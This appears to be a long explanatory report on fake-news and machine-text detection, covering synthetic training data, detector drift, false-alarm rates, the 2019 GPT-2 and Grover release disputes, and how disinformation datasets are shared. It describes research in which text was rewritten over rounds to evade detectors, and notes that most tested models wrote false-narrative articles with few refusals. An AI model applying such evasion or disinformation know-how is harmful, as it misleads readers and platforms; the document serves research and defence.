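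Another problem with the GossipCop result is that the full method and the earlier methods may have been tested on different proportions of real and fake news. The full method's F1 was 0.945 on real news and 0.883 on fakes, which is possible only if the test set had roughly two real items per fake. The test set listed in the paper has more than four. The researchers mention fixing the ratio in their test data, which may explain the difference, but the earlier methods' scores fit the listed ratio. A larger share of fakes raises the F1 on fakes even if the detector is no better. At the listed ratio, the same true and false positive rates would give an F1 on fakes of at least 0.81, so the improvement over 0.712 would remain but could be smaller than reported.

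Both tests used news from the same collection as the training data. The extra versions retold stories already in that data, so they may not help the detector recognize a new false story on another site.

Sittar and colleagues took the opposite approach and created new falsehoods. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, listed the main facts in true articles from a COVID-19 collection, altered one and rewrote the article to match. This gave 338 fake articles, which the researchers combined with about 2,500 real and fake articles from an existing dataset. When they tested BERT only on ordinary fake and real news, without any generated articles, a small addition helped slightly and larger ones hurt:

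| Generated share of training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.778 |
| 10% | 0.789 |
| 20% | 0.734 |
| 30% | 0.432 |
| 50% | 0.432 |
| 70% | 0.616 |
| 90% | 0.432 |

The turning point in this study is somewhere between 10% and 20%, but the figures are less precise than they look. The gain at 10% is only 0.011, and the identical score at three very different shares suggests that BERT had stopped learning and was giving nearly every article the same label. The fall could also come partly from having too few real articles. If 338 generated articles make up 30% of a training set, there is room for fewer than 800 others, so the researchers must have either repeated generated articles or left out most of the real data.

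The generated articles were also odd in ways that human-written misinformation rarely is. In one, a map of coronavirus cases became a map of "confirmed non-cases" credited to the Office of the Tax Collector. Another repeated the original warning that marijuana harms developing brains, then immediately claimed that it improves young people's thinking.

Tests that include generated fakes can hide a drop in performance on ordinary news. On a test that mixed the two, a classifier using features meant to capture factual inconsistencies improved steadily as the generated share of its training data grew, from an F1 of 0.529 with none to 0.695 at 90%, because it had become better at recognizing the researchers' own fakes. On ordinary news alone, the performance of conventional classifiers fell by 7.1% on average when their training data included generated articles.

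These studies don't agree on how much of the fake training text can safely be machine-written. Su and colleagues' detector still caught 80% of human-written fakes when a third of its training fakes were machine-written, and it missed nearly all of them only when every training fake was. Detection improved in Tong and colleagues' work, where about three-quarters of the available fakes were machine rewrites. Both teams generated their fakes from false stories written by people, while Sittar and colleagues started from true articles. How closely the generated fakes resemble human ones may matter more than their number, though the three teams also used different data and defined the shares differently.

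### Text from a changed or newer model

Machine-text detectors have a similar problem when the generator changes, even if only through fine-tuning. OpenAI reported in 2019 that its detection accuracy fell to 76% on text from a GPT-2 that it had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Reviews are short, which may account for part of the fall. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideologies, including white supremacism and jihadist Islamism. Detectors also had low accuracy on the resulting propaganda, although, according to OpenAI's account of the work, they could still give experts reasonable grounds for suspicion.

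Better detectors can still miss machine-written text that is made to look human. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, cite a 2025 experiment in which Pangram's detector recognized only 3% of the text from models fine-tuned to imitate particular authors. In their own experiments with abstracts of scientific papers, Pangram recognized 96% of ordinary machine-written versions. It recognized only 27.0% of versions that a language model had rewritten to look human, while a method that adapts to the texts it receives recognized 93.3%.

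Most detectors stay fixed between updates and judge each text separately. Ren and colleagues' method, a form of test-time adaptation, retrains the detector on the texts people submit, without knowing who wrote them. It relies on the fact that many machine-written texts in a large batch share features, even if no single one looks suspicious. The developers need a set of texts that people are known to have written, and the unlabeled batch. In its simplest form, the method looks for a classifier that

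- labels every known human text "human", and
- labels as few texts in the batch "human" as possible.

Suppose that people wrote 600 of 1,000 submitted abstracts. A classifier that labels all 1,000 "human" meets the first condition, which is to accept the known human texts, but does badly on the second, which is to label as few of the submitted abstracts "human" as possible. It can lower that number by finding features that machine-written abstracts have and known human ones lack, but it can't go below 600 without also rejecting texts that resemble the known human ones. The best classifier therefore separates the two groups, even though nobody has labeled any of the submitted abstracts.

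This works only if human and machine writing still differ. Ren and colleagues express the limit with the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two kinds of text have exactly the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all:

highest possible accuracy = (1 + distance) / 2

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on human and machine text. If the distance between human and machine text is 0.6, no detector can exceed 80%, and at 0, none can do better than chance. In the experiments, human and machine text were still almost perfectly separable with suitable training data, even in single sentences.

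The researchers repeated the contest for three rounds, each time producing new rewrites to get past the latest detectors. By the last round, an ordinary detector retrained on labeled examples from earlier rounds caught 49% of the machine text, and the adaptive detector caught 99%. Later detectors took more attempts to get past, but the rewriting eventually succeeded against every detector that was held fixed.

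The 27% and 93% results come from different test conditions, so the gap does not show that the adaptive method is a better detector in general. The adaptive method had access to unlabeled samples of the rewritten text, while Pangram's detector classified the text without any preparation. Pangram also received whole abstracts, while the adaptive detector received single sentences. The researchers counted Pangram's "AI-assisted" results as half right. A teacher with one suspicious essay has no batch to adapt to, so the method would suit a company or platform that receives many texts. Computing power should not be an obstacle, as training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

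Detectors can miss text from new models even when nobody has tried to disguise it. A detector that Ren and colleagues trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of the abstracts from another open model, gpt-oss-120b. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram's detector labeled only 34% of the model's abstracts as written or assisted by AI. An update in May greatly improved the result. At the time of the first test, Pangram itself had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues can't explain the difference, but suggest that the length of the texts or their own instructions to the model may have contributed.

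### When human writing changes

Detector developers can generate examples from a new model as soon as it comes out, but they have to collect human writing. To keep out machine text, developers such as Emi and Spero take their human examples from 2021 or earlier. As those examples age, ordinary changes in how people write could lead a detector to label newer human writing as machine-generated.

Ren and colleagues tested how a detector performs on writing later than its training data by pretending that language models had become common after 2010. They trained an ordinary detector on human abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones, all from before ChatGPT. Its false positive rate, the share of human sentences it labeled as machine-written, rose from 14% in 2010 to 27% in 2020. A widely used method for estimating the share of machine writing in a collection put the share at 15.1% for sentences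 from 2020, when the true figure was close to zero.

An adaptive detector stayed at about 90%. For this test, the researchers reversed the method, starting from known machine text instead of known human text. The reversed version missed more machine writing but made fewer false accusations.

The effect may already distort estimates of AI use. When the researchers trained detectors on abstracts from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025, the ordinary detectors estimated a rise in machine writing more than three times as large as the adaptive one did. The true figure is unknown, but Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive detector's, which suggests that a detector with enough varied training data can handle the change so far. Paying people to write new examples would help, but Ren and colleagues point out that paid writing also differs from ordinary writing. The same doubt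 applies to the hotel reviews that Ott and colleagues commissioned.

### How many flags are right

Even a detector that keeps its accuracy outside the laboratory can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 articles, 1% of them fake, and its detector correctly classifies 92% of the fake articles and 92% of the genuine ones. It flags 92 of the 100 fakes, but also 792 of the 9,900 genuine articles. Only 92 of its 884 flags are correct, or about one in ten.

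The general formula, with s as the share of fakes, t as the true positive rate and f as the false positive rate, is

share of flags that are right = s × t / [s × t + (1 − s) × f]

In a test set that is half fake, 92% of the same detector's flags would be right. Nothing about the detector has changed, only the mix of articles. Catching more fakes would barely help the platform, since even a detector that caught all 100 would be right in only 11% of its flags. Reducing the false positive rate makes a much larger difference:

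| False positive rate | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92 | 792 | 10% |
| 1% | 92 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 92 | about 10 | 90% |

A slow change in human writing could make a detector's flags much less reliable. If it raised the false positive rate from 1% to 2%, the share of flags that are correct would drop from 48% to 32%. The platform might not notice, because it has no labels for the articles it receives.

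A detector whose flags are right one time in ten can't safely remove articles by itself, but it can reduce reviewers' work. They would read 884 articles instead of 10,000 and miss only eight fakes. Reviewers can also look for evidence outside the text, which a text-only detector does not have.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, works with Pangram to track AI content farms, which are websites that publish large numbers of machine-written articles. Pangram's detector supplies the evidence of machine writing, and people review the results.

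Judging a whole site is easier than judging one article, because the detector's results on many articles can be combined. Suppose reviewers examine a site only if the 92% detector flags at least half of 20 sampled articles. If the detector's mistakes were independent, about one in a million sites written entirely by people would reach that threshold. The mistakes aren't fully independent, since a site's writers may share a house style that the detector mistakes for machine writing, but human reviewers can check for that. Reviewers also have to check the articles' claims before calling a site a source of misinformation.

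## Withholding the generator: GPT-2 and Grover in 2019

A model that generates training examples for a detector can also generate the same kind of text for propagandists. In 2019, two groups of researchers had to decide who should get such a model. OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 for almost nine months as part of a staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, usually from the smallest version to the largest, with time to study misuse between steps. Zellers and colleagues held back the largest Grover, Grover-Mega, for less than four months. In the meantime they used a gated release, giving the model to researchers who applied for it.

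### The timeline

Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, traced the releases and the disputes around them. The main events of 2019 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes the 124M version (124 million parameters). It withholds the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. |
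| May | OpenAI publishes the 355M version and starts sharing the two largest with selected partners. |
| Late May | Zellers and colleagues publish the Grover paper, the training code, the two smaller generators and discriminators of every size. Researchers can apply for Grover-Mega. |
| 6 June | Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announces that he has copied the largest GPT-2 and plans to publish it. He later decides not to. |
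| July | Zellers reports that more than 30 research teams have received Grover-Mega. |
| 20 August | OpenAI publishes the 774M version. |
| 22 August | Two students at Brown University publish OpenGPT-2, a copy of the 1.5B version (1.5 billion parameters). |
| September | The software company Salesforce publishes CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. |
| 17 September | Zellers and colleagues let anyone download Grover-Mega. |
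| 5 November | OpenAI publishes the 1.5B version. |

In February, OpenAI said it would discuss its strategy again in six months, but it did not promise to publish any of the larger versions. It first described the plan as a staged release in May.

### OpenAI's case for waiting

OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, lists four likely kinds of misuse: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI's staff had worried about the model for months. A senior staff member told Shevlane that people had urged the company not to release it before the American elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, the same person generated fake stories about Brexit and about a pop star caught shoplifting, and posted them without picking out the best ones to colleagues, who were alarmed by their quality.

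OpenAI knew that other groups could build a similar model, but argued that withholding GPT-2 would at first limit how many organizations might publish one and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI could also watch how people used each version before publishing the next. Shevlane sees this staged release as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn how a technology affects society only after it has spread too widely to withdraw.

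Watching how people use the smaller versions helps only if it predicts how they will use the larger ones. If propagandists have no use for a model until its articles make sense for a whole page, every version below that level will look harmless. Before publishing the 355M version, OpenAI considered not only observed use but also how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human work this took, how soon others might publish something similar, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It concluded that many groups could already train a model about as capable as the 355M version.

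OpenAI also had later models in mind when it withheld GPT-2. Researchers in the field normally publish their models along with their papers, and OpenAI expected this to become dangerous as models improved. Staff told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic. They wanted to start changing the custom while the stakes were low, so that researchers would be used to caution when they needed it. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. Critics who argued that GPT-2 was harmless answered only part of OpenAI's case. But if the first model withheld turns out to be harmless, people may take the next warning less seriously.

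Some outsiders agreed with OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to find out what was true. It was responding to the common objection that society had already coped with Photoshop, which also makes fakes easy to produce.

### The case for release

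Rowan Zellers, lead author of the Grover paper, argued in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, July 2019) that keeping a generator from researchers was more dangerous than releasing it. He thought that Grover could do little harm, that a serious adversary could easily train a similar model, and that researchers needed the model itself to develop defenses.

He thought the harm was limited because Grover's articles were long enough to contain mistakes that people and software could catch, and because a propagandist would need a lot of human labor to keep the articles on message. But the Grover paper had found that readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than the human-written originals, and in August OpenAI cited that finding as a reason for more caution about releasing language models. The two positions are compatible if the danger depends on how many staff a propagandist has,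 since an office that already employs writers could have them select and correct a model's output.

The second point in Zellers's essay was that Grover-Mega cost only $35,000 to train. The paper says $25,000, and the difference is probably the $10,000 that the team spent on collecting the data. Either sum is trivial for a government, which could afford a much larger model, but it is a lot for one person sending spam. Withholding the model could therefore still have kept it from people with little money or skill.

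Zellers based his case mainly on the need for defenses. Computer-security researchers test their systems against the strongest attack they can build, and he wanted researchers to use Grover-Mega in the same way. With the weights, they could try other sampling methods and subjects, or turn the generator into a detector. He considered letting them query the model through an interface that hid the weights, but thought this would either fail to prevent misuse or get in the way of research.

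OpenAI's detection experiments only partly support him. Training the company's RoBERTa detector required only GPT-2's output, not its weights, but researchers need control over the generator to produce training examples for every sampling method.

Solaiman and colleagues answered that releasing a generator enables misuse as well as defense. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with releasing detectors when it published its own in November, since people with a copy could get better at evading detection. The company also doubted that detectors could make up for the harm a generator might do. In August, it estimated that a detector in everyday use would probably have to be at least 99.9% accurate, well above what existing methods achieved.

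Shevlane adds that a detector protects nobody until someone uses it. Websites would have to pay to run it on everything people post, and their users would have to accept this. In an interview, Zellers conceded that platforms would need to adopt detectors and that the public would need to care about the difference between real and fake news. Shevlane also asked him why releasing a generator with a detector should make the world safer, when releasing 1,000 machine guns with 1,000 bulletproof vests would not. Zellers said he would not give everyone machine guns, but would let researchers study them. This supports gated release, which is how he handled Grover-Mega until September, but not letting everyone download the model.

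A day after the announcement, the research and teaching group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). It presents the case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

### The charge of hype

Many researchers suspected that OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had briefed a handful of journalists before the announcement, and some researchers complained that reporters could try the model before scientists could. One researcher joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points. GPT-2 did lower the record perplexity on that test, which measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles, from 18.3 to 17.5. But OpenAI was worried about how convincing the model's long passages were, which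 perplexity doesn't measure directly.

Shevlane explains why the suspicion was hard to avoid. A company that calls its model dangerous is also claiming that the model can do something new, and researchers compete for credit for new abilities. University researchers already resented the attention company labs received for similar work. Some also feared that exaggerated claims would lead to disappointment and then funding cuts. OpenAI also had a possible financial motive, because in 2019 it was moving away from nonprofit status and raising money.

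The interviews suggest that the worry inside OpenAI was real, although they were with its own staff and took place afterwards. They also show that the company wanted attention. The senior staff member told Shevlane that OpenAI expected other companies to start discussing the technology soon and wanted to frame the discussion first. In January 2019, Google researchers had described "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting potential use of one of their own models.

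Some of the exaggeration came from people outside OpenAI. Zellers's essay puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, which cites "concerns about malicious applications".

### How well Grover's restrictions held

Zellers did little to check who was asking for Grover-Mega. He told Shevlane that he searched the web for an applicant's name, and that it might help to have a real-sounding name and a university email address. An impostor could have passed this test by using a real researcher's name. Once a team had the weights, only that team could keep them from spreading. Shevlane reports no leak from any of the teams, but nobody seems to have been able to detect one. Zellers called the process far from ideal because it took a lot of time and his group had made up the rules alone. He suggested that reviewers might study a smaller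 version of a risky model, then vote on whether researchers should publish the full one.

People could also use the full-size model without applying, through a public website where Zellers's group let anyone enter a headline and receive an article. According to *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector*, an informal user test from around the time of the launch, the site first ran the full-size model, then a version of about 345 million parameters, and later the larger one again. The tester compared this to a back door to the full-size GPT-2, because the two models had the same architecture and size. Website users receive text rather than weights, so they cannot retrain the model, and the operators can limit or stop their use, but text is enough for someone who only wants a few fake articles.

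The same test casts some doubt on the detector that was supposed to make release safe. The tester found that the website's detector was very accurate on news written by Grover but usually mistook Grover's fiction for human writing. This was one person's impression rather than an experiment, but it fits the later finding that detectors do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

The published discriminators may have offered another way around the restrictions. Zellers and colleagues published the largest one in May, and Shevlane leaves open whether an attacker could have recovered the generator from it. That discriminator started from a slightly earlier checkpoint of the training run that produced Grover-Mega. Training it to classify articles would have changed its weights, and it is unclear how much of its ability to write survived. If most of it did, an attacker could have obtained a generator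 nearly as good as the one the group withheld.

The training code had the clearest effect. OpenAI had kept its training code private, while Zellers and colleagues published theirs. The notes to the *code for Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) explain how to train the model and collect the news articles. Training still required a large cluster of TPUs, Google's specialized chips, but for anyone who could get access to one, much of the remaining work was already done.

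When Zellers and colleagues removed the application form in September, they wrote that there was little harm in releasing their model because several months had passed and other large models were now public. They also thought Grover-Mega was of little use to anyone outside the field, since it was expensive to run and the website was available.

### Copies of GPT-2

OpenAI let selected outsiders study the larger models, but on strict terms. By August it had four partners:

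- Cornell University studied whether people believed the generated text.
- The Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model.
- The University of Oregon studied its biases.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning.

Partners signed an agreement that ruled out commercial use, use beyond the agreed project, and sharing the model with others. In some cases, OpenAI gave them a secure interface to the model instead of its weights. OpenAI published the agreement so that other organizations could use it.

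These terms kept the number of copies small, but they also gave other researchers a reason to build their own models. When Zellers's group asked for access, OpenAI offered a demonstration of the second- or third-largest model, without the weights or any control over the sampling method. The group considered this useless for research. OpenAI was using top-k sampling, whose output is relatively easy to detect, and the group wanted to study a method that a real adversary might prefer, so it trained Grover. The Brown students who made OpenGPT-2 had also first wanted to study GPT-2 itself. Shevlane directly connects the restrictions on researchers to the copies that later weakened the staged release.

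Leahy, an undergraduate who had never worked with this type of model, spent about 200 hours copying GPT-2, using computing time from Google worth around $43,000. He estimated that the code OpenAI had published was about 80% of what he needed. The secrecy attracted him because he thought of himself as a hacker and assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. In June he announced he would publish his model unless someone changed his mind.

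Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the GPT-2 researchers called Leahy the next day. Clark told him how Russia had used disinformation on social media when it annexed Crimea. This made Leahy take the dangers more seriously, but he still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that researchers had to be able to delay a release without facing ridicule, because one day a model might be truly dangerous. Leahy did not want to become famous for breaking that norm.

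The model he withheld posed little threat, since it turned out to be weaker than even the smallest GPT-2. Still, OpenAI's argument about norms persuaded him even though he had rejected its argument about misuse. But it took two long conversations to persuade this one student, and OpenAI could not count on hearing from everyone with the same plan.

**OpenGPT-2.** When OpenAI published its 774M model on 20 August, it wrote that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the largest size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released one. They were master's students with no earlier experience of language modeling, according to *OpenGPT-2*. They took Grover's code, changed the training task to match GPT-2's, and kept most of the settings. They followed OpenAI's published description of its training text, collecting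 web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted for. The copy's perplexity scores were similar to GPT-2's on most tests and, according to Shevlane, were generally between those of OpenAI's two largest versions.

The students argued that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to copy, and that they had shown GPT-2 was not. They repeated Zellers's point that large generators were the best available defense against generated text. They had sent technical questions to GPT-2's developers and received no reply, and they did not tell OpenAI's policy team about their plans.

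Salesforce's CTRL let users choose the kind of text it wrote, for example in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. This reduced one obstacle to using language models for propaganda, since critics had said that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be useful for it. Salesforce asked users not to promote violence or hatred with the model, but acknowledged that this request had no legal force. Its researchers argued that publication makes results reproducible and helps people develop defenses. They also argued that scientists can't be expected to restrain themselves, which Shevlane calls arguably circular as a justification for their own release.

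Salesforce also said that experts at the Partnership on AI, whose members include many companies and nonprofits, had reviewed the plan. Shevlane found that the review was limited. The Partnership's staff gave Salesforce a list of questions, and the researchers' answers remain confidential. The staff made no recommendation, and nobody consulted the member organizations.

### The price of a copy

Estimates of the cost of such a model varied by a factor of more than 25:

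| Model | Estimated by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | Zellers | $25,000 to $35,000 |
| Leahy's copy | Leahy | about $43,000 |
| OpenGPT-2 | Gokaslan and colleagues | about $50,000 |
| A GPT-2 copy, with more than a month of slow training | Gokaslan | under $10,000 |
| GPT-2 | Researchers at Salesforce | $250,000 |

These are mostly estimates for one successful attempt. The Brown project used $500,000 worth of computing time in all, though Gokaslan said most of it was wasted. He and Cohen trained ten models, and the first was the best.

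None of the copiers paid these prices, because Google gave them the computing time. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work that used its TPUs so that others would rent them. Leahy had found his equipment too weak and was ready to give up when Google offered him a much larger system. After Leahy attracted attention, the Google team asked the Brown students to publish quietly. In August, Nvidia, whose chips compete with Google's, published code for training even larger models. A shortage of computing power might have kept people from copying GPT-2 for longer if the companies selling computing power had not been looking for customers.

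### A partial success

Shevlane estimates that the staged release made a malicious user wait about four to seven months before they could download a model similar to the largest GPT-2. Four months from February is mid-June, soon after Zellers began sending Grover-Mega to applicants. OpenGPT-2 appeared after just over six months, and by the end of the seventh anyone could download CTRL and Grover-Mega. The lower figure therefore makes sense for someone who could get past Zellers's checks, and the higher one for someone who waited for an unrestricted download.

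He calls the result a partial success because several groups with similar models withheld them. Hugging Face, a company known for sharing its models, said in May that it would not publish a larger version before OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a 345M version of its own generator, although it thought the danger of fake news was overstated. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and released the code but not the weights, a decision an OpenAI staff member attributed to fear of bad publicity. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard did not release their 1.4-billion-parameter model.

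Companies may have found withholding easier than universities did. They review papers before publication and can stop a release, and they employ lawyers and press officers who worry about the consequences. A university has little power to stop its researchers from publishing. Shevlane also points to the size of the field, in which nearly 500 organizations had papers at one large conference in 2020. A delay fails as soon as any group with enough money and skill decides to publish, and GPT-2 used methods that were already well known.

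The delay gave OpenAI time to build a detector, work with its partners and start a discussion about publication. But nobody can say what misuse it prevented, since little is known about misuse even after the models became public.

### What OpenAI's monitoring found

When OpenAI published the 1.5B version of GPT-2 in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the model as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for this and no cases of it. Its partners at Middlebury had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, but had not found any who had done so.

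OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and that motivated people could train a model without waiting for a release. The finding also comes from a period when OpenAI had published only the smaller versions, and the 774M one had been public for just 11 weeks. Successful misuse is hard to see, because detectors often missed text from fine-tuned models and a government planning a propaganda campaign would be unlikely to discuss it on a public forum. OpenAI also had few people for the task. In April, a member of its policy team had warned that the company was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions about release.

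OpenAI gave several reasons for publishing the last version. Readers had found its text only slightly more credible than the 774M model's. The company also wanted to complete the staged release as an example for other developers. The senior staff member later admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models already available had also contributed. By then, withholding the model did little to limit access to such a model, because OpenGPT-2 had been public for more than ten weeks.

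### How those involved have judged it since

Gokaslan still thought that copying GPT-2 had been too easy for a staged release to work. Leahy had once planned to break the norm, but he later called publishing everything at once and mocking those who don't "one of the worst systems" he could imagine, and said he had been part of the problem. The senior OpenAI staff member said in 2020 that within a few years it would seem odd that researchers had ever published everything.

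Shevlane thinks the staged release would have been stronger if more researchers had been able to study the model. Fewer of them would then have needed to build their own copy, and OpenAI would have learned more about the risks than its own staff and four partners could discover. In 2019, the company seemed to have to choose between giving researchers access and keeping the weights from spreading.

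OpenAI avoided much of that conflict with GPT-3, the successor it described in May 2020. The next month, it announced an interface that let people send text to the model and receive its output, while the weights stayed on the company's computers. OpenAI could check how people used the model and cut off anyone who broke its rules. Another staff member described this to Shevlane as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Zellers had rejected this kind of compromise a year earlier, but many academic researchers came to use the interface. GPT-3 was also much harder to copy, because training it took more than 100 times as much computing power as GPT-2.

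## How the datasets are released and whether they escape

Datasets are harder to control than a model behind an interface like GPT-3's, because researchers need their own copy of the texts to train a detector, and the publisher cannot withdraw a copy once it has been downloaded. Dataset builders therefore have to decide before release what to publish and who may have it. The risk is an escape, in which deceptive research text or a restricted generator reaches people its makers did not intend or is used in ways they did not intend.

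### Open downloads and application forms

OpenAI let anyone download text from GPT-2 while it was still withholding the larger versions of the model. It published two million generated training samples, 500,000 from each of the four model sizes, including the 1.5B version. For each size, half the samples were generated at temperature 1 and half with top-k sampling (k = 40). The human-written text consists of 250,000 documents from the test portion of WebText, the collection of web pages OpenAI had made for GPT-2. The download page gives an email address for people who want their work removed.

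Releasing samples helps a propagandist much less than releasing weights does, because the supply is limited and the propagandist can't choose what a random sample is about. The samples were still enough for researchers to start work on detecting text from the largest GPT-2 model.

Zellers and colleagues released RealNews, the 120 gigabytes of news articles they had trained Grover on, through an application form. The University of Washington's *Application to download RealNews dataset* asks for a name, affiliation, job title and purpose. Applicants must accept a licence that allows only research and education and forbids disinformation, profit and passing the files to anyone else. They also had to write to Zellers and have a Google Cloud account that he could give access to.

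The same licence covers Grover-Mega, the model that generates fake news. Anyone has been able to download the model since September 2019, but people have to apply for the genuine articles.

### Genuine text is often more restricted than fake text

Copyright probably explains much of this difference, and some later dataset builders give it as their reason. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a collection of 1.3 billion news articles that only people with an institutional affiliation and a stated research purpose may download. The restriction is meant to keep the collection within the exceptions that many countries' laws make for research. For LiveFact, Xu and colleagues store only the title, source name and publication time of each web page they use as evidence, not the full text.

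*Lost in Speech* (2026) presents a benchmark for which a language model rewrote articles from four Kazakhstani news outlets to include false or contradictory statements. The researchers published the full rewrites for anyone to download. They released only links, labels and other metadata for the original articles and for a set of fake stories written by people, so users have to find those texts on the web. The links for the fake stories lead to fact-checkers' reports.

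Roy and colleagues, by contrast, include 10,448 New York Times stories alongside the machine-written versions in their open download on Hugging Face.

Publishing links instead of articles makes a dataset less useful for training detectors. Web pages disappear, so a team that downloads the articles two years later gets fewer of them, as Elmas found with tweets. Each team also has to extract the text from the pages itself. If this leaves stray menus or line breaks in the human articles, and the machine-generated ones have none, a detector can tell them apart by errors that the dataset's builders never saw.

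Some builders withhold human-written fakes because they could do harm. The F3 dataset from *Fighting Fire with Fire* comes with its code, prompts and machine-written disinformation, but without the real misinformation that some of that disinformation was based on. This avoids spreading stories that have already misled people, but it also leaves out the examples that are hardest for detector builders to replace. The VLPFN dataset described in *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* includes human-written fakes, along with real articles and machine-written fakes. Its makers withhold a list of news articles that may be especially vulnerable to their method.

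Other collections are openly available. Chen and Shu put LLMFake on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. HC3, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, pairs questions with answers by people and by ChatGPT. Its English part has 24,322 questions, 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers, according to *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), which introduced it. Most of the questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

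Open release makes it easy to reuse a dataset without checking it. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) loaded HC3 from Hugging Face and got 47,734 pairs of answers, but only 23,363 remained after repeated questions were removed. The download probably holds everything twice, once in a combined file and once by subject. Splitting it at random without removing the repeats would put many of the same texts in both the training and test sets.

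The table compares ten collections, including two sets of generated disinformation whose builders disagreed about how much to publish.

| Collection | Form of release | What that includes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 output (OpenAI) | Open download | Samples from every model size, at a time when OpenAI withheld the larger models |
| RealNews (University of Washington) | Application and licence | Genuine articles for research or education only; the code for rebuilding the collection is open |
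| HC3 | Open download | Human and ChatGPT answers |
| LLMFake (Chen and Shu) | Open download | Machine-written misinformation |
| F3 (*Fighting Fire with Fire*) | Partial release | Code, prompts and machine-written disinformation, without the original human-written misinformation |
| 1,200 disinformation articles (2023) | Open release | Generated articles and code, intended for research |
| Personalized disinformation (2024) | Partial release | Generated texts without the prompts; the researchers may forbid commercial use and re-sharing |
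| VLPFN | Open release | Real articles and both kinds of fake, without the list of vulnerable articles |
| New York Times set (Roy and colleagues) | Open download | Original stories and machine versions |
| *Lost in Speech* | Partial release | Machine rewrites in full, but only links to the originals |

Two stricter options are to publish code without text or to publish nothing. Zellers and colleagues took the first option with their collection program, which anyone with enough computing power can use to gather similar news pages from Common Crawl. Researchers often withhold only part of a dataset. The RAID organizers kept the labels of their test texts private, and Xu and Yan could not republish the posts they had collected from X.

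### What withholding the text achieves

*Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) had ten language models write 120 news articles each in support of false narratives. The paper estimates that producing all 1,200 with ChatGPT would cost about $10, and concludes that withholding the data would not effectively reduce the risk.

The models' own safeguards would not have stopped anyone either. People read the output of seven models and found that Falcon refused 35 of 120 requests and ChatGPT refused three. The other five wrote every article without a disclaimer.

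This argument works well for ordinary generated text, which a propagandist has no reason to take from a dataset, but less well for fakes that have been checked or improved. Huang and colleagues employed about 400 workers to confirm that their inserted sentences were false, and some newer generators keep rewriting a story until it gets past a detector. Repeating that work costs more than generating the text alone. The price also doesn't matter when fake text spreads by accident, because people who mistake a generated article for news weren't looking to generate one.

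*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) reports a more cautious release, which an ethics board approved. The researchers published the generated texts but not the prompts, and reserved the right to limit the data to non-commercial research and to forbid re-sharing. They describe this as a compromise between preventing misuse and letting others repeat the study.

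That is almost the reverse of F3, whose builders published their prompts. Withholding the prompts protects the more reusable part, because a prompt can produce fakes on new subjects, while a published article is only one fake. But the earlier team warned that a determined attacker could write better prompts than theirs. If so, secrecy would mainly hinder unskilled attackers and detector builders who want to run the same prompts on a newer model.

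### Copies of restricted data

No technical barrier stops an approved applicant from copying a file for a colleague. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and by then at Hugging Face, called gating unreliable for anything people can download, because researchers share within their own circles and a publisher can't see them do it. She still considered gating useful because it makes sharing harder.

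Her example of a leak is Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, let people use the model through a hosted service before publishing the weights, which leaked 12 days later. This confirms that restricted generators can leak, but Stable Diffusion was in heavy public demand, and far fewer people would want a file of fake news articles.

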